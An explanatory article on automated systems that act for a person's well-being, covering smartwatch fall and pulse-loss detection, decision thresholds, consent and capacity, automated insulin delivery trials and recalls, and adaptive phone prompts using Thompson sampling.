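# AI systems that make decisions for a person's own well-being

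## What it takes to decide on someone's behalf

Some computer programs make decisions or act for the good of a particular person. They collect data about that person, combine it with other knowledge, and then set a medicine dose, send a warning or call for help, sometimes before any human has looked at the case. Doctors, parents and guardians have long made such decisions for other people, and medicine and law have rules about when and how they may do so. Software raises these questions of when and how in a new form, because one company can apply one rule to millions of people at once. The *subject* of such a decision is the person whose data the system uses and whose well-being the decision should serve. The *operator* is the company, clinic or agency that runs the system and sets its limits.

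An everyday example is the Apple Watch, which can call the emergency services after a fall without approval from anyone at Apple or in the wearer's family. According to Apple, when the watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays an alert. The wearer can drag a slider to call the emergency services or tap a button to dismiss the alert. The watch does not call by itself if the wearer is moving. If the wearer has been still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with an alert that grows louder. When the countdown ends, the watch calls the emergency services, plays a recorded message and sends the wearer's location. It then messages the wearer's emergency contacts.

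### From data to action

Most systems of this kind collect data, estimate the person's state, look up external knowledge and compare the options. They then act, ask or hand the case to a human, and monitor the result. A second watch feature, Loss of Pulse Detection, shows the early steps in more detail. It looks for cardiac arrest in people who are alone when their heart stops. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes how it works.

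The watch measures the wearer's pulse through the skin with a light sensor and detects movement with a motion sensor. To estimate the wearer's state, the software applies three tests in sequence. First, the pulse signal must drop suddenly while the arm is still. Second, a machine-learning model must calculate that the pulse has probably stopped. Third, the watch switches on additional lights and detectors to rule out a weak pulse. If all three tests point to a loss of pulse, the watch checks on the wearer, first with a visual notification and strong vibration, then with sound as well. The wearer can end the process by tapping the screen or deliberately moving an arm. After 35 seconds without a response, the watch tries to place the call.

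A watch that calls emergency services needs little external knowledge, meaning information beyond the subject's own data. Apple's feature needs the right emergency number, and picks one where a country has several. A program that renews prescriptions needs far more, such as guidelines, drug interactions and dispensing records. Systems differ just as much in the last step, which is following up on the decision. A watch has little left to do once an ambulance is on its way, but an insulin pump can use the glucose measurements after one dose to correct the next.

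When the system's confidence is low, or the case falls outside its limits, it can hand the decision to a human, which is called *escalation*. This helps only if someone is available and has time to deal with the case.

Cardiac arrest is too rare for researchers to equip volunteers and wait for cases, so Shah and Sunshine's team recorded patients whose hearts doctors had briefly stopped during a planned test of an implanted defibrillator. The team found that a tourniquet on the arm produces a similar signal at the wrist, and used tourniquets to collect more data. When hundreds of people wore the watch in daily life, it placed one needless call in over 21 person-years. That rate is low for one wearer, but across a million people wearing the watch all year it would mean roughly 48,000 needless calls. Because the rate is based on a single event, it could easily be several times too high or too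 low. The evidence that the watch detects arrests is weaker, since it comes from participants who simulated them. The researchers also work for the company that makes the watch.

### When to act, when to ask

A system that is never certain needs a rule for how much doubt to tolerate. The standard rule, from decision theory, is to choose the action with the highest expected value. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applies it to scheduling meetings. His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value for the user.

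The same reasoning applies to a fall. Let *p* be the probability that the wearer needs help, *M* the loss if the watch fails to call when she does, and *N* the loss if it calls when she does not. The expected loss is *p* × *M* from staying silent and (1 − *p*) × *N* from calling. The watch should call when staying silent has the larger expected loss, which happens when *p* is greater than *N* / (*N* + *M*). For rare events 1 − *p* is nearly 1, so it works almost as well to act when the probability of harm times the resulting loss exceeds the loss from acting needlessly.

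Suppose a missed emergency does 100 units of harm and a needless call does 1. The watch should then call whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1% by the simple version, or 1/101 (0.99%) by the exact formula. Both assume that the call averts all the harm. If help arrives in time in only half of all emergencies, a call prevents 50 units of harm on average, and the threshold doubles to about 2%.

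Suppose the system can also ask the wearer whether she is hurt. Again with invented figures, let the harm from asking be 0.1 if she is well, because the question annoys her, and 5 if she is hurt, because it delays help. Expected harm is then lowest if the system does nothing when the probability that she is hurt is below about 0.1%, asks when it is between 0.1% and about 15%, and calls for help at once when it is higher. Because asking does relatively little harm, the option to ask raises the threshold for calling without asking from 1% to about 15%.

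A lack of response is also evidence of injury. Suppose the chance of serious injury is 2%, and that injured wearers fail to respond 90% of the time and uninjured wearers 5% of the time. If the wearer doesn't respond, the chance of serious injury rises to 27%. This is why both watches try to rouse the wearer before they dial. In one of the Google studies, the check-in appeared 16 times, and responsive wearers cleared it 15 times.

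If a needless call had a weight of 10 instead of 1, because the wearer dreads ambulances or local dispatchers have more calls than they can handle, the threshold for calling would rise from 1% to about 9%, leaving aside the option of asking. For a wearer with a 5% chance of serious injury, the system would call under the first set of weights but not the second, even though the sensors, model and estimate are the same. Whoever chose the weights judged how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unwanted ambulance, and medical data cannot settle that.

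Horvitz points out that a designer who picks a threshold has assumed a set of utilities without stating them. Medical statisticians infer such utilities from the thresholds people choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% would imply a ratio of 19 to one. Patients and clinicians can reasonably differ over such thresholds, so a single default will suit some people and not others. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

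Developers make these choices in practice. The developers of Pulsewatch, a system that monitors stroke survivors for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), designed its algorithm to minimize false alerts so that patients wouldn't become anxious, according to *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection*. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* gives some support for this choice. In a two-week trial with older stroke survivors, false alerts were associated with lower health-related quality of life and less confidence in managing chronic illness, and the effect grew with the number of alerts. But a design that reduces false alerts will usually miss more true cases, and a patient who most fears a second stroke might have accepted more false alerts, despite the anxiety, to avoid missing one.

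When a system calls emergency services on someone's behalf, a false alarm can keep other callers waiting. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025) reports that dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, received more than 300 accidental alerts in a single weekend in 2023. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) covers eCall, the system that lets a crashed car dial for help. It reports that about a third of eCall's automatic calls in Britain in 2024 were false alarms, compared with about three quarters of the calls people made by pressing the button. A rule that considers only the subject's own well-being leaves out the other callers, so the system's operator has to decide whether to count them.

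### What counts as good for the person

Weighing a person's interests against each other requires some view of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort such views into three families. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, whether or not it makes her feel better. According to objective-list theories, certain goods, such as health, knowledge, friendship and independence, benefit a person even if she doesn't care about them.

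Theories of well-being can disagree about whether a smartwatch that detects a fall should call an ambulance. Suppose a woman of 82 falls at home and cannot get up. She once spent three frightening weeks in hospital and has told her daughter that she never wants an ambulance again. A hedonist would compare her pain on the floor with her fear in the ambulance and the misery of another hospital stay, and could decide either way. A desire theorist would start from what she told her daughter and might have the watch call the daughter instead. Many desire theorists would first check whether her wish rests on a mistake, since they count only what a person would want if she knew the facts, and she may wrongly believe that every ambulance trip ends in a hospital stay. Someone who works from a list of goods would probably call the ambulance, because health is on nearly every list, though independence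 is on most of them too.

Operators seldom state a theory of well-being, but their choice of data commits them to something close to one. A program that raises a user's daily mood ratings improves how her life feels. One that follows her stated preferences gives her what she wants, and one that keeps her glucose within a target range protects a particular good, her health. The choice of measure makes no practical difference when the three agree, as they do for an unconscious person who would want to live, but it matters when someone wants something that is bad for her by the measure in use.

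Under any of these theories, a correct estimate of what would benefit someone does not by itself give anyone permission to do it. An adult who understands her situation may refuse something that would do her good, and doctors must ordinarily respect the refusal.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much permission a system needs depends on what it does without a human. Liu and Liu propose a five-level scale for clinical software in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (2026). The right-hand column below applies their levels to the fall, and the example for A4 is invented.

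| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Records the fall in a health app |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends an action | Displays advice to call for help |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and carries it out once a human approves it | Readies the call, which the wearer starts with the slider |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, with no approval of the particular case | Dials after a minute of stillness and a countdown |
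| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages a problem over time and adapts its own course | Rearranges the wearer's care as her falls become more frequent |

Liu and Liu assign a level to each pairing of a task and an action within a workflow, so one product can sit at several levels, as Apple's watch does. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) recommends such a mixture, with a system acting alone on some patients' cases and only supporting the clinician on the rest.

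Consent changes most between A2 and A3. Up to A2, a human who can see the case gives *case-specific approval*, agreeing to each action before it happens. Liu and Liu require that approval to be explicit and informed. At A3, the system performs *delegated actions*, which it carries out within set limits and without case-specific approval. Any agreement must come earlier, before anyone knows the circumstances. A4 arguably strains consent further, since the range of actions may itself change after the subject has agreed to it, but case-specific approval has already ended at A3. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses a separate scale and also places the critical transition at the step from advice to delegated execution.

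The line between A2 and A3 is less clear in practice. A clinician who approves hundreds of prepared orders in a shift may stop reading them, and a system labeled A2 then works at A3. The approval may also come from the clinician rather than the subject, so A2 guarantees only that a human agreed, not necessarily the subject. A 30-second countdown lets the wearer stop the call if she is awake, but her silence doesn't count as approval, because she may be unconscious. Liu and Liu offer the scale as a viewpoint and have not yet shown that different assessors would assign the same system to the same level. They also regard more autonomy as optional, so A1 or A2 may remain the right place to stop.

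### Consent given early, and people who cannot give it

Delegated action usually relies on *standing consent*, which a person gives once, in advance, to a class of later actions. The value of this consent depends on how the person gave it. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, collects the conditions that philosophers and lawyers place on valid consent. The person must communicate it, free from coercion and from domination by the party who asks. She must be mentally fit, pay attention, intend to consent, and have true and complete beliefs about the matter. The other party must not mislead her, and she must meet legal requirements such as a minimum age.

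Software companies rarely meet that standard. Singh traces their usual practice to the doctrine of "notice and choice", under which a company discloses what it will do with people's information and asks them to accept. People accept because the terms are complex and not open to negotiation. Fall detection can run without even that acceptance. Apple turns it on automatically for users who have entered an age of 55 or over, so a wearer may never have expressed agreement to it, although she can switch it off. Most people would probably be glad of the default, which suggests that it benefits them but not that they consented to it.

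Standing consent can also become outdated. A man who agrees at 60 to automatic emergency calls may feel differently at 85, when he has a terminal illness and a firm wish to die at home. To keep his consent current, the operator would have to remind him of it from time to time and make it easy to withdraw.

Withdrawing consent, like giving it, requires *decision-making capacity*, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice at the time when it must be made. A person's capacity can vary with the decision and the time. Someone with early dementia may be able to decide who should visit her but not to compare two operations, and she may be able to make a decision in the morning that she cannot make by evening. An unwise choice does not prove that someone lacks capacity. The test in a watch is crude compared with this definition. It detects that the wearer has neither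 moved nor touched the screen, and the operator treats that as a sign that she cannot decide for herself.

There are two main standards for deciding on behalf of a person who lacks capacity. *Substituted judgment* means deciding as she would have decided, while the *best-interests standard* means deciding by what is best for her, all things considered. If the woman who dreaded ambulances is now unconscious, the first standard supports not calling one, provided she meant her remark to cover an emergency this grave. The second probably supports calling, with her remark as one consideration among several. Substituted judgment resembles the desire theory of well-being but differs from it, because people also decide for the sake of others. She might have refused treatment to spare her daughter the work of nursing her, knowing she would be worse off.

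### Checking decisions and answering for them

Humans can review a system's decisions before or after they take effect. In *prior review*, someone checks each decision before it takes effect. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge et al., 2025) describes DAISY, a British prototype that questions emergency department patients, takes their measurements and suggests possible diagnoses and tests. A practitioner then approves, amends or rejects its findings. In *retrospective review*, someone checks all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. This takes less time per case and can reveal patterns that no single case would show, but it comes too late for the patient affected by a mistake. For that reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing human oversight before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence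 Agents in Nephrology* proposes sorting a system's tasks in advance, by how much harm an error could do, into those it may execute automatically, those a clinician must confirm and those it must escalate.

If a decision goes wrong despite the checks, someone has to answer for it, which can mean accountability or legal liability. *Accountability* is the duty to explain the decision, accept criticism of it and correct what caused the error. *Legal liability* is exposure to a penalty or a compensation claim under a particular body of law. One often exists without the other. A hospital may investigate an error openly and change its procedures even though no court would order it to pay. A manufacturer may owe damages for a defect that none of its staff could have noticed.

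The American Medical Association has suggested assigning accountability for AI systems that perform clinical functions according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). For the watch, this would make the manufacturer accountable for the alarm threshold, since it chose the threshold and has the data on false calls, and the wearer accountable for a decision to switch the feature off. The framework is not binding, and it is hardest to apply where several systems act in sequence. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles on such arrangements and describes how an error in one component can pass through the others until nobody can trace its source. It also cites research on mixed teams of humans and AI in which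 people tended to take the responsibility for failures while the system as a whole got the credit for successes.

Townsend and colleagues asked 20 people in the United Kingdom who should deal with the harms of medical AI. The participants saw responsibility as shared but placed it mainly with regulators. The researchers chose them for their varied views, and 17 of the 20 identified with a minority or marginalised group, so their answers cannot be taken to represent British opinion in general.

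## Insulin pumps that set the dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up sugar from the blood, so they have to take it for life. Many people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin, eventually need to take it too. The right dose is hard to find. Too little leaves blood glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years and can lead much sooner to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause confusion, loss of consciousness or death.

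Automated insulin delivery gives much of this dosing to software. The first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, was approved in September 2016 (Jendle, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*). Implanted defibrillators have acted on people's bodies without case-specific approval for longer, but only in emergencies. The 670G adjusts its dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and makes many of those adjustments while the wearer is asleep. Nobody could approve each one at that rate. The wearer gives standing consent when she starts to use the system, and the doses between meals are then delegated actions.

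### One control cycle

*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Edris, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of an automated system. A sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin every one to five minutes. An algorithm on the pump or a phone forecasts glucose over the coming hours. The pump then delivers rapid-acting insulin under the skin. Older pumps either left every dose to the user or could only pause insulin when low glucose was approaching, while newer ones can also increase it.

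In a simplified example with invented figures, a woman's sensor reads 200 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per deciliter) at 3 a.m. Fifteen minutes earlier it read 188, so her glucose is rising by 4 every five minutes and will reach 224 in half an hour if nothing changes. That is 104 above her target of 120. One unit of insulin lowers her glucose by about 40, so she would need 2.6 units, but 1.2 units from an earlier dose are still active, which leaves 1.4. The software gives only part of the correction at once, say 60%, or 0.84 units, if that is below its limit for a single automatic dose. Five minutes later it repeats the calculation with a new reading and counts the 0.84 units as active.

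Insulin under the skin keeps working for several hours. A program that looked only at the latest reading would dose repeatedly before the first dose had taken effect, so the pump's program has to track how much insulin is still active. When glucose is falling, the program reduces or stops the dose. A reading of 100 that is dropping by 5 every five minutes gives a forecast of 70 in half an hour, and the pump would suspend delivery. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already given, so the program makes only partial corrections and limits the dose. A few experimental devices can also infuse glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* reports no severe lows and no ketoacidosis with one of these devices, though some participants had nausea or skin reactions.

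Commercial products calculate the dose in different ways. The 670G uses a method also used in industrial controllers, based on how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing, and it allows for insulin already given. Systems developed at the University of Cambridge use a model of the person's glucose to predict the effect of different doses, and choose the one with the best predicted result.

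Choosing a pump's glucose target means weighing the small, slow harm of higher glucose against the rare, sudden harm of a low. The 670G normally aims for 120 mg/dL, and the wearer can temporarily raise the target to 150, for example before exercise. A target below 120 would bring glucose closer to that of a person without diabetes but leave less room for error before a low. Designers of fall detectors face a similar tradeoff between needless calls and missed emergencies.

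### Who announces the meals

Almost all current systems are *hybrid*. The software delivers background insulin and corrections without asking the user, but she has to announce each meal, usually by estimating its carbohydrates, and confirm a dose. She has to do this because food raises glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it, so a dose given only after the sensor registers the meal comes too late.

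A *fully closed-loop* system doesn't require users to announce meals. Such systems are more practical in type 2 diabetes, where most people still make some of their own insulin. Hybrid systems also require less effort from people with type 2 diabetes. In the hybrid trials that Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery*, participants mostly entered a fixed dose or a rough meal size instead of counting grams of carbohydrate.

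Di Molfetta's team found larger gains with fully closed-loop systems than with hybrid ones, but the two kinds of system were tested in separate trials with different comparison groups. In two fully closed-loop trials from Cambridge, participants could not see their sensor readings during the comparison period, whereas the comparison group in the largest hybrid trial could see its readings and act on them. Some of the apparent advantage of full automation may therefore come from being able to see the readings. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* (Seese, Boughton and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that should give a fairer comparison, because both groups have a working sensor for 26 weeks. The team has published the protocol but no results yet.

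### Results in adults and children

Most trials measure success by *time in range*, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. Many also report HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months.

*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 randomized trials with 786 participants. Compared with conventional insulin treatment, automated delivery increased the time blood glucose stayed in the target range by about 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. The time glucose was too low hardly changed.

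That average probably overstates what someone would gain at home. Half of the trials took place in hospital, some used a different glucose range, and most were small. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) describes the largest, which followed 319 people for 13 weeks. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Di Molfetta and colleagues pooled nine trials with 714 participants and found a difference of 18 points, but rated the certainty of that estimate as low. Automation improved time in range across these analyses, but the size of the improvement depends a good deal on who takes part and what they would otherwise have used.

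One of the Cambridge trials tested the fully closed-loop system on 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. These patients are hard to treat because failing kidneys clear insulin slowly and the right dose can shift. Each participant spent 20 days on the automated system and 20 days on conventional treatment, in random order. Time in range was 52.8% with the system and 37.7% without it. One participant had a severe low (one that requires another person's help) during the automated period, but while the algorithm was not running. The software is therefore unlikely to have caused it by setting too high a dose, but people who rely on such a system still have to manage their diabetes when it is off.

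For young children, the main evidence comes from a 13-week trial that Edris and colleagues review. Researchers assigned 68 children aged 2 to under 6 to an automated system and 34 to their usual pump or injections plus a glucose sensor. Time in range rose from 57% to 69% in the automated group and from 55% to 56% in the other, an adjusted difference of 12.4 points, or about three hours a day. But 60% of the children in the automated group had an adverse event, compared with 32% of the others. The main cause was high glucose after a problem with the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin under the skin.

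Trials in older children and teenagers also point to a risk of ketoacidosis with automated pumps. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* reports eight cases among 519 participants, seven of them in the automated groups. A pump holds only rapid-acting insulin, so the body soon runs out if the tubing fails, whereas someone on injections usually has a long-acting dose to fall back on. Edris and colleagues attribute the cases in their own review to failed infusion sets or inconsistent use, not to the algorithm.

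How much an algorithm helps can also depend on the hardware. In another trial in Edris's review, participants used the same Cambridge algorithm on two different sets of equipment. Those with one set kept the automation running 93% of the time, and those with the other only 40%.

### What short trials leave open

Most trials of these pumps last weeks or months, which is too short to measure effects on blindness, kidney failure and heart disease, which take years to develop. Doctors have good reason to expect fewer of these complications with better glucose control. The trials are also too small to measure rare harms reliably. In Ali's analysis, the estimated odds of severe hypoglycemia were about twice as high with automation as with conventional treatment, but the data were compatible with anything from roughly one-fifth to 21 times the odds. The difference was not statistically significant,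 and the range is too wide to show whether automation raises or lowers the risk.

Participants and staff also know who has the pump, which can affect how closely people watch their diabetes and how they answer questions about satisfaction. Glucose readings are harder to influence, but the sensor that guides the dosing often supplies the trial's outcome as well. If a sensor always read 15 mg/dL too low, the software would keep the wearer's true glucose 15 mg/dL too high, and the trial would still record success. HbA1c is an independent check. It also improved, by 0.8 percentage points in Ali's analysis, but only three of the ten trials reported it.

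Clinic records cover longer periods. *Effects of automated insulin delivery systems on glucose control* (Singh, Imberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 142 adults with type 1 diabetes at six Swedish clinics for a median of 1.7 years. Time in range increased by 14.5 percentage points within the first few months. People who started at 50% gained 19 points on average, compared with 7 for people who started at 70%. Some of that pattern would appear without treatment, because people with an unusually bad first measurement tend to score closer to their normal level the next time.

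The Swedish study had no control group, but it included a year of glucose data from before the switch. Glucose levels improved soon after the switch and stayed better, so the pump is the most likely cause. Four people had severe low blood sugar, linked to exercise or to insulin they had dosed by hand. Nobody had ketoacidosis, but the 142 participants used the pump for only about 240 years in total, so the true rate could still be around one case per 100 users a year.

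### Alarms, manual mode and recalls

Nobody reviews an automatic dose before the pump delivers it. Oversight relies on limits that the manufacturer and clinician set in advance, on alarms, and on the wearer's ability to take over. In the 670G trial, Jendle's team recommended alerts at 70 and 300 mg/dL. The wearer can switch off the automation, and the pump then delivers insulin at rates that she or her clinician has programmed. Clinicians can review the data at the next appointment.

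In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the outer limits on what a device may do, and for whom, before any patient agrees to use it. According to an FDA notice, Control-IQ+, the dosing software on Tandem's t:slim X2 pump, may raise, lower or suspend background insulin based on sensor readings and forecasts, and may also give correction doses. The pump is for people aged two and over.

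After a device is authorized, regulators learn about its faults mainly from manufacturers and users. In the United States, a "recall" can be a software update or new instructions as well as the removal of a product. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes an error in the dosing software. When the pump lost contact with the sensor and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software filled in the glucose trend incorrectly and could then give too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and run the pump on its programmed profile. The record covers 85 units. Later that year, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025), the company reported another defect, which could trigger an unexpected correction dose and cause low blood sugar.

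The recalls with the most reported injuries involve pumps that failed to deliver insulin. In the spring of 2026 Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5, recalled pods whose internal tubing could tear and leak. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* lists 476 serious injuries and no deaths. The leak might not set off an alarm, so the agency warned users not to rely on alarms alone. The software cannot detect the leak directly, and it may hold back later doses if it counts the leaked insulin as active. It can detect that glucose is not responding as expected, and may then restrict automatic delivery and ask the user to investigate. This escalation helps only if the user is awake and knows what to check.

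The recall for a separate Omnipod fault came late. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports that it covered about 7 million pods, around 60% of which had already been used or had expired.

In November 2026, certain Tandem Mobi pumps detected blockages that did not exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. MedTech Dive describes an earlier fault in the same model, in which the pump wrongly detected a motor failure and stopped, with four serious injuries reported. Stopping insulin, even as a precaution against a possible fault, is dangerous for someone who depends on a steady supply, and more so if she sleeps through the alarm.

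These counts cannot be used to rank the products by safety, because they do not include how many people used each device or how many injuries went unreported, and a report does not prove that the fault caused the harm. They still show that testing the dosing algorithm covers only part of what can go wrong.

### Accepting the risk for oneself or for a child

Some people with type 1 diabetes built their own automated systems before companies sold any. They connected commercial sensors and pumps using software that other patients had written and shared online. Edris and colleagues excluded from their review any do-it-yourself systems that had not been evaluated to a regulator's standard.

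There is a strong case for letting adults assemble the software for their own pumps and choose its settings. Someone who does this bears the consequences of the settings she chooses, and she has probably learned more about how the system works than most people who sign a consent form. She may also reasonably judge that years of dosing by hand would be more dangerous. But she still relies on code that others wrote, and she may not be able to judge its rarer failures. No manufacturer has a duty to trace every user when someone finds a fault.

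Her willingness to take a risk herself does not settle what she may choose for her child. A three-year-old cannot consent to a pump, so the parents must decide using the best-interests standard, because a child that young has never held views about medical treatment that they could follow. Edris and colleagues cite research that links prolonged high glucose in young children with differences in brain development and lower scores on cognitive tests, and severely low glucose is also dangerous. Parents who accept an authorized pump rely on trials and a regulator's judgment, but those who build one have to supply more of that judgment themselves, and their child bears the physical risk if they are wrong.

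The child's part in the decision should grow with age. The 670G trial accepted participants as young as two and sought agreement from those old enough to give it, as well as formal consent. Outside a trial, there is no set time when children are asked for their agreement. A teenager may be using a pump that her parents chose ten years earlier, and she can switch off the automation or stop announcing meals without telling anyone. In one trial with newly diagnosed young people aged 10 to 16, the median participant used the automation only 66% of the time. Asking a teenager again whether she wants the automation, and on what terms, would renew the standing consent and might reveal why she turns it off.

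### Why delegation works for insulin

Insulin dosing suits delegation to software for several reasons. The software controls one quantity, glucose, and can measure it every few minutes. Each automatic dose is small, and if one is slightly wrong, the pump can adjust after the next readings, usually long before the error does serious harm. People also largely agree about the goal, since a glucose level of 40 or 400 mg/dL is bad for the person under any theory of well-being.

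Without automation, a person with diabetes has to calculate her own doses several times a day, often while busy or tired, and nobody does it while she sleeps. The software therefore mostly replaces her own work rather than a doctor's attention. In the dialysis trial, most participants reported spending less time managing their diabetes with the system than without it.

### Glucose and the rest of life

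More time in range is not always worth the burden of wearing a pump, even though people agree that extreme glucose levels are bad. The pump is attached to the body day and night, sounds alarms and keeps reminding its wearer of the illness. About a third of the Swedish patients reported skin reactions. In the 670G trial, six of the 129 people assigned to the pump withdrew because of the burden, compared with three of 123 on injections. Di Molfetta and colleagues also found an average weight gain of 1.6 kg, based on two trials, which many people with type 2 diabetes would consider a drawback.

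Most trials that measure quality of life find little change or a modest improvement. In the 319-person trial, most questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, even though the automated group gained more than three hours a day in range. In a French trial with 17 participants, sleep was less fragmented with automation. The sleep result was only just statistically significant, and the other questionnaires showed no difference, so it may be due to chance.

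In the second Cambridge trial, 28 adults with type 2 diabetes used the fully closed-loop system for eight weeks. Their glucose was in the target range 66% of the time with the system and 32% without it, the largest gain in any of the trials Kitsios and Trakatelli review. Yet participants worried more about hypoglycemia while using the system, even though they spent no more time with low glucose. Glucose measurements alone would not have shown this worry. Handing the dosing to a machine may have unsettled them, or they may have worried because they could now see their sensor readings, which were hidden during conventional treatment.

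Despite these drawbacks, high proportions of participants in several trials said they would recommend the system to others, and in *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England* only 15 of 435 users stopped using it. The drawbacks do suggest that wearers should have a say in the settings. Someone whose alarms keep waking her might choose a higher threshold for the high-glucose alert and accept a few more hours above range, while someone who fears a low at night might prefer a higher target. Clinicians can advise on the medical risk of either choice, but they can't tell from a glucose chart how much a wearer values a night's sleep.

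## Phone programs that learn when to prompt a person

Some phone programs decide several times a day whether to send a person a prompt to walk or brush her teeth. Researchers call programs of this kind *just-in-time adaptive interventions*. The programs base their decisions on data from a phone, a wearable device or an electric toothbrush. Unlike an insulin pump, which acts on the body directly, they can only send a message, and the person decides whether to act on it.

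These programs decide whether to prompt a person at set moments called *decision points*. HeartSteps, an early program for inactive adults, had five a day, from the morning commute to after dinner. Oralytics, for people at risk of dental disease, has two a day, one for morning brushing and one for evening brushing.

The program also needs a score, called the *reward*, for how each decision turned out. Oralytics bases its reward on brushing quality, which *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) defines as the seconds a person spends brushing minus the seconds she spends pressing too hard.

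A reward based on brushing alone would favor a prompt whenever it might add a second or two. But prompts interrupt people, and someone who gets too many may start to ignore them all. These drawbacks are the *burden* of the intervention. *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics reward, which was designed to keep this burden low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prompt would add 8 seconds of brushing. The program should send it if the designers treat an interruption as equal to 3 lost seconds, but not if the woman has had prompts all week and they treat one more as equal to 10. As with the fall detector, the designers have to choose these weights.

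Some moments are unsuitable for a prompt, regardless of the reward. HeartSteps sent no suggestions to people who were already walking or might be driving, and users could turn them off for up to eight hours at a time.

### Thompson sampling

The program starts with little evidence about whether prompts help a particular person, and it can gather more only by sending some. Oralytics uses a form of *Thompson sampling*, one of the bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and recording the results. Under Thompson sampling, the chance that the program sends a prompt equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that prompting is the better choice.

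Suppose a woman brushes her teeth on half of all evenings when she gets no prompt. Prompts either help her, raising that to 70%, or irritate her, lowering it to 40%. The program starts with a probability of 50% for each, so it has a 50% chance of prompting her on the first evening. It sends a prompt and she brushes. She is 1.75 times as likely to do so if prompts help (70% against 40%), so the probability that they help rises to 64%, and so does the chance of a prompt the next evening. If she then gets a second prompt and doesn't brush, the probability falls to 47%. If she brushes after seven of the first ten prompts, it is 86%.

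A simpler program would always take the option with the higher expected value, as in the fall detector example. That works badly when the program still has to learn. Suppose the woman doesn't brush after either of her first two prompts. The probability that prompts help drops to 20%, and her chance of brushing is now 46% with a prompt, compared with 50% without one. The simpler program would stop prompting and never get the evidence that could correct its estimate. Even if prompts do help her, there is a 9% chance that she doesn't brush after either of the first two. Thompson sampling would still prompt her on one evening in five, and a few successes would bring the rate back up.

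### Keeping some chance in every decision

Thompson sampling can also come to favor one choice so strongly that it rarely tries the other. After 30 prompts and 21 brushings, the program in the example would prompt the woman on all but about one evening in 250. A real program has to estimate how often she brushes without a prompt, and it would have almost no recent evenings without one to learn from. If she had started to brush every evening out of habit, the program could keep attributing the brushing to its prompts. If a new job disrupted her routine and made reminders useful, a program that almost never prompts would take months to detect the change.

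Unlikely choices by the program also make the data harder to analyze. To compare similar occasions with and without a prompt, researchers give more weight to results that followed a choice the program was unlikely to make. If an evening had only a 1% chance of passing without a prompt and did so, its result counts as a hundred results, so one unusual evening can distort the estimate of the prompts' effect.

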